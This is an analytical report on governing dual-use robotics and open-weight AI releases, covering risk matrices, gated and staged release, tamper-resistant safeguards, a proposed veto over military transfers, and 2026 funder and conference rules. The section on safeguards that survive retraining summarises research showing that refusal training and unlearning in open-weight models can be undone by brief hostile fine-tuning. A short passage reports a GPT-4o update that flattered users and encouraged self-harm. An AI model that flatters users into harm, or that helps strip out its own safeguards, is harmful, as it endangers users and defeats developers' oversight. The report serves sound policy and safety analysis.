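One tool for the evaluation is a 3×3 matrix. The user rates likelihood and severity as low (1), medium (2) or high (3) and multiplies the two numbers. A score of 1–3 is low risk, 4–6 is medium and 6–9 is high.

The following ratings of three releases are illustrative. Someone could misuse a surgical-robot controller to kill a patient, but this is unlikely and would affect one person at a time, so likelihood and severity are both low, although a hospital might reasonably call any death severe. A mature, well-documented vision-navigation package would appeal to any drone maker who faces jamming, so misuse is likely. Its severity is medium because each copy guides one drone. A swarm library of rough research code is hard to get working, which makes misuse less likely, but severity is high because an attack by dozens of coordinated drones could do great harm.

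| Release | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Label in the cell | Band in the key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surgical-robot controller | 1 | 1 | 1 | Low | Low |
| Swarm library | 1 | 3 | 3 | Medium | Low |
| Vision-navigation package | 3 | 2 | 6 | High | Medium and high |

A score of 3 has one rating in the matrix's cells and another in its key, and a score of 6 falls into two of the key's bands. Two cells score 3 and two score 6, so the rating is unclear in four of the nine cells. Under the key, a low-risk release may need no precautions, a medium-risk one needs some, and a high-risk one needs drastic measures or should not happen. Depending on how the laboratory reads the matrix, it might therefore post the swarm library with or without precautions, and release the vision package with safeguards or not at all.

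Following the cell labels would give bands of 1–2, 3–4 and 6–9. A laboratory that wants to publish more freely could choose 1–3, 4–6 and 9. The right boundaries depend on how much risk people are willing to tolerate, which can't be worked out by multiplication. The laboratory should set the boundaries before it rates its own work, or it will be tempted to pick ones that let it publish.

The ratings also show only the order of likelihoods and severities, not their size. Suppose low and high likelihood meant 1% and 50%, and medium and high severity meant 10 and 1,000 deaths. The expected number of deaths would then be 5 for the vision package and 10 for the swarm library, although the swarm library has half the score.

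The matrix also doesn't account for marginal risk unless the user adjusts for it, so a tenth autopilot scores as high as the first. Ratings go out of date too. If coding agents made the swarm library easier to use and so raised its likelihood rating to medium, its score would double to 6 without any change to the release.

### Ways to release less

Righetti and Boulanin treat openness as a continuum and list several options between full publication and secrecy. The simplest is to leave out problematic details, as some researchers did when they wrote about the misuse of AI in drug discovery. A robotics laboratory might publish its navigation method but withhold the trained model. Withholding the model stops people who can run software but can't rebuild it. It also prevents other laboratories from checking the results, and most affects students who can't afford to repeat the training. The protection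 ends once another group recreates the missing part and publishes it.

A staged release gives people access in steps, as OpenAI did with its language models from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain that developers can use the early stages to watch for unexpected uses and change their plans. Honest users outside the first group have to wait, and may fall behind competitors who got access earlier. Once the last stage makes the weights public, the developer can't withdraw them. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the previous version. It could not have reversed a release of gpt-oss-120b in this way, because that model is open-weight and is downloaded over 3 million times a month.

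A developer could stay involved for longer by keeping part of a model on its own server and putting the rest on the user's machine, or by giving users an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted for them. Casper and colleagues report that this kind of encryption is practical only for models with up to tens of millions of parameters. Small object detectors are within that limit. But both arrangements need a connection to the developer, so neither would work on a jammed drone or on a crop drone over a field with no phone signal.

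Gated access means releasing the work only to people who identify themselves and accept conditions. The best data comes from Hugging Face, where some developers require users to accept terms and others also ask users for information about themselves. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues examined 2,875 popular models in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) and found that gated ones accounted for about 3.6% of downloads in 2025. Only a third of those downloads were of models whose developers also asked for users' information.

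These figures suggest how copies of models spread, though they don't show whether a gate ever stopped a dangerous user. Three organisations that convert other people's models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. One converted version of Meta's Llama 3.2, a gated family, made up about 1% of downloads, but the ranking doesn't show whether people had to pass a gate to get that copy.

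A gate on robot software would also need a licence that forbids reposting, because a user who received the code under MIT or Apache 2.0 could lawfully republish it the same day. The toolkit would then no longer be open source, and the laboratory might need export licences for some of its foreign users. Honest users would have to register for each gated package, which is a burden when a robot depends on hundreds of packages that a build server downloads automatically.

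Righetti and Boulanin point to gene synthesis, where companies that make DNA to order commonly ask customers to identify themselves and state the intended use. A software gate is weaker because a toolkit's publisher can check a user only once, after which the user can make unlimited copies. A DNA company has to make something for every order, so it can check the customer each time. In robotics, the closer equivalent of a DNA company is a firm that sells robots or onboard computers.

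A laboratory could instead release a less capable version, such as a swarm library that runs only in simulation or controls no more than five drones. This prevents casual users from launching a large swarm, but also prevents a rescue team from using forty drones to search a hillside. If the release includes source code, a capable programmer can extend the library and share the result. Publishing a weaker model carries another risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones.

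Technical safeguards include monitoring, protection against tampering, and geofencing, which keeps a drone out of forbidden areas. They work best in finished products whose maker controls the hardware. In open software they mostly prevent accidents and casual misuse, because anyone who can change the code can remove them, and a modified copy can spread as easily as the original. A geofence may also block flights that honest users have permission to make. A manufacturer can lock the device so that only approved software runs, but the GPL's rule on consumer products may oblige it to provide the keys that unlock it.

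### Safeguards that survive retraining

Users of an open-weight model can switch off any filter that runs beside it, so a lasting safeguard has to be in the weights. Developers commonly train a finished model to refuse harmful requests or to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Casper and colleagues found that attackers could consistently undo this training within dozens of steps of further training, where a step is one small adjustment to the model's parameters. Researchers who propose new defences often report that they resist thousands of training examples, but the best lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers tested them.

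Tse and colleagues add that unlearning tends to obscure knowledge without removing it. Even when the knowledge is gone, a user can supply it again in the prompt. More recently, researchers have sought mathematical guarantees of safety, but nobody has yet demonstrated them on the largest models.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data looked more promising, because the model then never learns it. One filtering method needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and models trained on the filtered data resisted thousands of steps of retraining. Casper and colleagues caution that retraining on this scale may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) later concluded that filtering may have little or no effect on resistance to tampering. Its experiments reproduced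 the same resistance in an unfiltered model, with little computation, by expressing the model's parameters in a different form. The filtered models' lack of dangerous knowledge therefore probably wasn't what made them slow to retrain.

These experiments concern language models. Robot vision models have a more basic problem because users are supposed to retrain them. A farmer trains a detector to recognise wheat rust by the same process that a weapons maker uses to train it to recognise tanks. A detector that resisted retraining would be useless to the farmer, and no safeguard can distinguish the two users without examining their training images.

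Developers could at least test how their models behave after hostile retraining. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing so before release. They also describe statistical tests that can show whether two models are related. An investigator with the software from a crashed drone might use such a test to find out whether the drone's detector came from a public YOLO release. This would provide better evidence about which releases end up in weapons, though it would not prevent an attack.

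### Education, rewards, screening and red lines

Righetti and Boulanin's four practices are meant to make this kind of assessment routine. The first is to teach dual use in core robotics courses, for example while students design a robot for a particular job, because separate ethics classes can seem unrelated to engineering. Universities could start without waiting for national or international agreement.

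They also want the field to reward risk assessment. Funders could require it, journals could have experts review it as a contribution in its own right, and professional societies could supply checklists. Awards would be the easiest to introduce because they need much less agreement than rules, but unlike a funder's requirement, they would mostly reach people who already care about the subject.

The most contentious practice is moderating the spread of high-risk material by restricting access to repositories and screening work before publication. BioRxiv and medRxiv, which host biology and medicine papers before peer review, already screen submissions for threats to health or biosecurity. Righetti and Boulanin write that arXiv, which roboticists use, has no such mechanism. They suggest that robotics societies define levels of risk, much as biologists have biosafety levels. Low-risk work would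 face no screening, medium-risk work some, and high-risk work additional measures. Mainstream venues would not accept work in an "unacceptable" category.

Biology is an imperfect model for screening robotics research because its screeners mostly read papers. Someone who reads a paper about a virus still needs a laboratory and practical skill to use it, but a robotics paper may link to software that already works. Righetti and Boulanin argue in IEEE Spectrum that harm from open robotics is probably more likely than harm from nuclear or biological research. A single robotics attack would usually do less damage, though, so a screener would have to judge many moderate risks instead of a few catastrophic ones. If one server refused a paper, its author could also post the code on GitHub. The author would lose some visibility and credit, which matters to an academic but hardly at all to an anonymous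 programmer.

The last practice is to agree on red lines, meaning uses or projects that the field rejects. Righetti and Boulanin consider the 2022 pledge by robot makers too narrow, and expect a wider agreement to be difficult because people disagree about what is acceptable. They suggest starting with individuals and companies, who could write their own terms of use and deny updates to violators. They say the roadmap calls for a cultural shift more than for added regulation or administrative burden. The teaching and prizes fit that description, but screening papers and checking users' identities would clearly be a burden. They give no evidence that any of the four practices has reduced misuse, in robotics or elsewhere.

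### A veto over military transfers

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, argue that assessments and ethics statements achieve little unless someone has the authority to refuse. They propose an institutional veto, a formal power to stop the transfer or use of research when there is a credible risk that it will end up in weapons. Universities could write this veto into their licensing contracts, and funders could make it a condition of grants.

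One version is a university committee of three researchers, two ethics or policy experts, two representatives of affected communities and a lawyer. Five of the eight votes would block a project. The committee would have 30 days to decide, and for a military grant, missing that deadline would count as permission. A researcher could appeal the decision. The community representatives would have full votes and be paid.

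Sahoo and colleagues write that the veto should cover transfer and deployment but not inquiry or publication. But in the same paper they propose committee review before publication and list the release of code to a public repository as a trigger. The distinction also fails for open-source software, because publishing the code transfers it. The veto would therefore either have no effect on open releases or be a power to stop publication.

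The precedents they cite have the same limitation. Ethics boards can stop a medical experiment before it starts to protect its participants, but they have no authority over how others later use the findings. Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and can't be downloaded. Export controls mostly exempt published software. All three are better precedents for a veto over contracts than over code.

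Sahoo and colleagues' example of a trigger is also narrow. It covers only research that has both a direct application to autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and a military link, such as defence funding or explicit discussion of weapons in the publication. Betaflight would clearly not meet it, because it is general flight software and most of the attack drones that use it have human pilots.

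### Checking the model behind the veto

Sahoo and colleagues support the proposal with a small mathematical model. It measures how enforceable responsibility is when n people or institutions share it:

enforceability = αⁿ⁻¹ / n

Here α is the chance that each further actor coordinates with the others, which the paper sets at 0.95. With its default of six actors, the result is 0.95⁵ / 6, or about 0.13.

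Each institution also chooses a level of restraint, r, between 0 and 1. Its payoff is:

β(1 − r)r̄ + γr − κr²

The average restraint of its competitors is r̄. The first part is the gain from accepting military work (β = 0.8), which in this formula grows as competitors refuse more of it. The second part is the prestige from restraint (γ = 0.3), and the third is the cost of restraint (κ = 0.6). The payoff is highest where its slope is zero, so γ − βr̄ − 2κr = 0. If all institutions behave alike, r equals r̄, and voluntary restraint settles at γ / (2κ + β) = 0.3 / 2 = 0.15.

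The share of harm prevented is then the level of ethics documentation multiplied by enforceability and by restraint. With complete documentation and no veto, the share is 0.13 × 0.15, or about 2%. For an institution with a veto, Sahoo and colleagues simply set enforceability to 1 and restraint to whatever level the veto imposes. If that level is 0.9, the veto prevents 90% of the harm in the model.

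| Assumption, with complete documentation | Enforceability | Restraint | Harm prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No veto | 0.13 | 0.15 | 2% |
| Veto raises restraint only | 0.13 | 0.9 | 12% |
| Veto raises enforceability only | 1 | 0.15 | 15% |
| Veto raises both | 1 | 0.9 | 90% |

The veto's success is therefore an assumption, not a result. The model does not include the possibility that the committee decides wrongly, a licensee lies or an engineer downloads the code without asking. If the six actors still had to cooperate to carry out the committee's decision, the 90% would fall to 12%.

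The formula for enforceability is also open to question, because every additional actor counts as a weakness in it, even though a longer chain also contains more people who could refuse. If each of six actors had an independent 10% chance of stopping a harmful transfer, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Sahoo and colleagues themselves describe grants, licences and partnerships as separate points where somebody could refuse. The model helps show why an institution that refuses military money may lose out to one that accepts it, but it isn't evidence of how well a veto would work.

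### Capture, academic freedom and relocation

A government could use a veto committee to suppress research that embarrasses it. To reduce this risk, Sahoo and colleagues propose narrow triggers, public decisions, appeals and yearly reviews. They argue that some risk of abuse is better than the present near-absence of limits. Righetti and Boulanin similarly worry that laboratories, companies or governments could use screening as an excuse to close their research. A university that depends on defence contracts could also weaken the veto by appointing a committee that approves everything, and then cite those approvals when criticised.

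Giving votes to affected communities doesn't settle whose interests should prevail. Sahoo and colleagues expect these communities to restrain military research, and people whom an army has wrongly targeted may well want that. But residents of a Ukrainian city under drone attack are also affected, and they might vote to release anything that helps their air defences.

Academic freedom is at risk even if the committee behaves well. Sahoo and colleagues point out that a 30-day review is short compared with a research project, but it is long for software. PX4 and its sister projects took in nearly 50 code changes a day in 2025, so a committee could review major releases at most. A laboratory can set limits without overriding its members. Bristol Robotics Laboratory's *Code of Conduct on Applications of Robotics* rules out work whose purpose is to harm humans, but commits the laboratory not to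 make members join any particular project or disadvantage them for their choices.

The law may not permit a university to refuse military work. Many German universities have "civil clauses" that commit them to peaceful research. According to a summary by Altiorem, a court in Bavaria concluded in March 2026 that the state could prohibit such clauses.

A researcher whose project is refused can also take it to a university without a committee. Sahoo and colleagues answer that a universal veto would burden everyone equally, but countries at war are unlikely to adopt one. They concede that repositories can't stop people from copying code and sharing it elsewhere. Volunteer projects such as Betaflight may have no university or grant through which a committee could act. PX4 began at a public university, but a committee there would have had to veto it before the code was public, when there may have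 been little sign of military use.

### What funders, conferences and societies require in 2026

The DFG, Germany's main research funder, asks applicants to check whether their results could be directly misused for significant harm. If so, they must describe in the proposal how they will assess the risks and benefits and what they will do to reduce the risk. If their university's rules require an opinion from an ethics committee for security-relevant research, they include that too. The Joint Committee, which the DFG runs with the national academy Leopoldina, helps institutions set up these committees. This is close to what Righetti and Boulanin want from funders. The word "directly" is open to interpretation, though, because the developer of a general navigation library could argue that any misuse would need further engineering.

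Most projects under Horizon Europe, the European Union's current research programme, have had to focus on civil applications. ERA Portal Austria's *EU research and innovation funding expands to defence and dual-use technologies* (2026) reports that an amendment in June 2026 opened the European Innovation Council's funding to companies developing defence and dual-use technology. The Brussels Times' *EU innovation funding shifts gears, backs defence, dual-use tech development* lists robotics among the eligible fields and gives limits of €2.5 million for grants and €30 million for equity investments.

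The next Horizon programme may go further. Ekaterina Zaharieva, the EU's research commissioner, told Science|Business that it would be "open to dual use by default" because the division between civil and defence applications is often artificial. The EUA, which represents European universities, wants dual-use activities confined to clearly identified calls with strong safeguards. A robotics project's military potential could soon help its application for EU funding while also requiring a risk plan in Germany.

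Conference rules vary more. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, refuses research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems". It says models with a high risk of misuse should come with safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept. Authors must complete a checklist and can lose a publication for violating the conference's ethics code. A general toolkit would pass the lethality rule because increasing lethality is not its primary goal.

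NeurIPS enforces these rules lightly. According to its call for ethics reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026), these reviewers mainly see papers that the ordinary reviewers have flagged, and they advise on risks and possible remedies. The programme committee decides, and rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation. It has invited the authors in those cases to revise and resubmit.

The main robotics conferences ask for less. ICRA's *Important Information on Technical Papers*, for the field's flagship meeting in 2027, requires authors to disclose AI-generated content but not to assess dual use. CoRL's *Instruction for Authors*, from the 2026 robot-learning conference, requires a section on the work's technical limitations but none on misuse. The harm rule in Robotics: Science and Systems' *Call for Papers* for 2027 covers experiment participants, animals and the environment,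 so it might not apply to publishing a drone's targeting software.

Robotics: Science and Systems also threatens to penalise authors who promise to release code and then don't, including by withdrawing their paper. The rule supports reproducible science and is good for most papers. But it would give an author who discovers a serious danger after submitting a reason to publish the code anyway, unless the organisers granted an exception.

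The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society (RAS), which runs ICRA, has a committee that could propose such exceptions. According to IEEE RAS's *Responsible Research and Innovation in Robotics and Automation Committee*, it will monitor dual use and misuse of robotics and suggest responses, from research practices to policy advocacy. Righetti chairs the committee, whose remit is to propose actions to the society's governing board. It has no power to screen papers or penalise authors.
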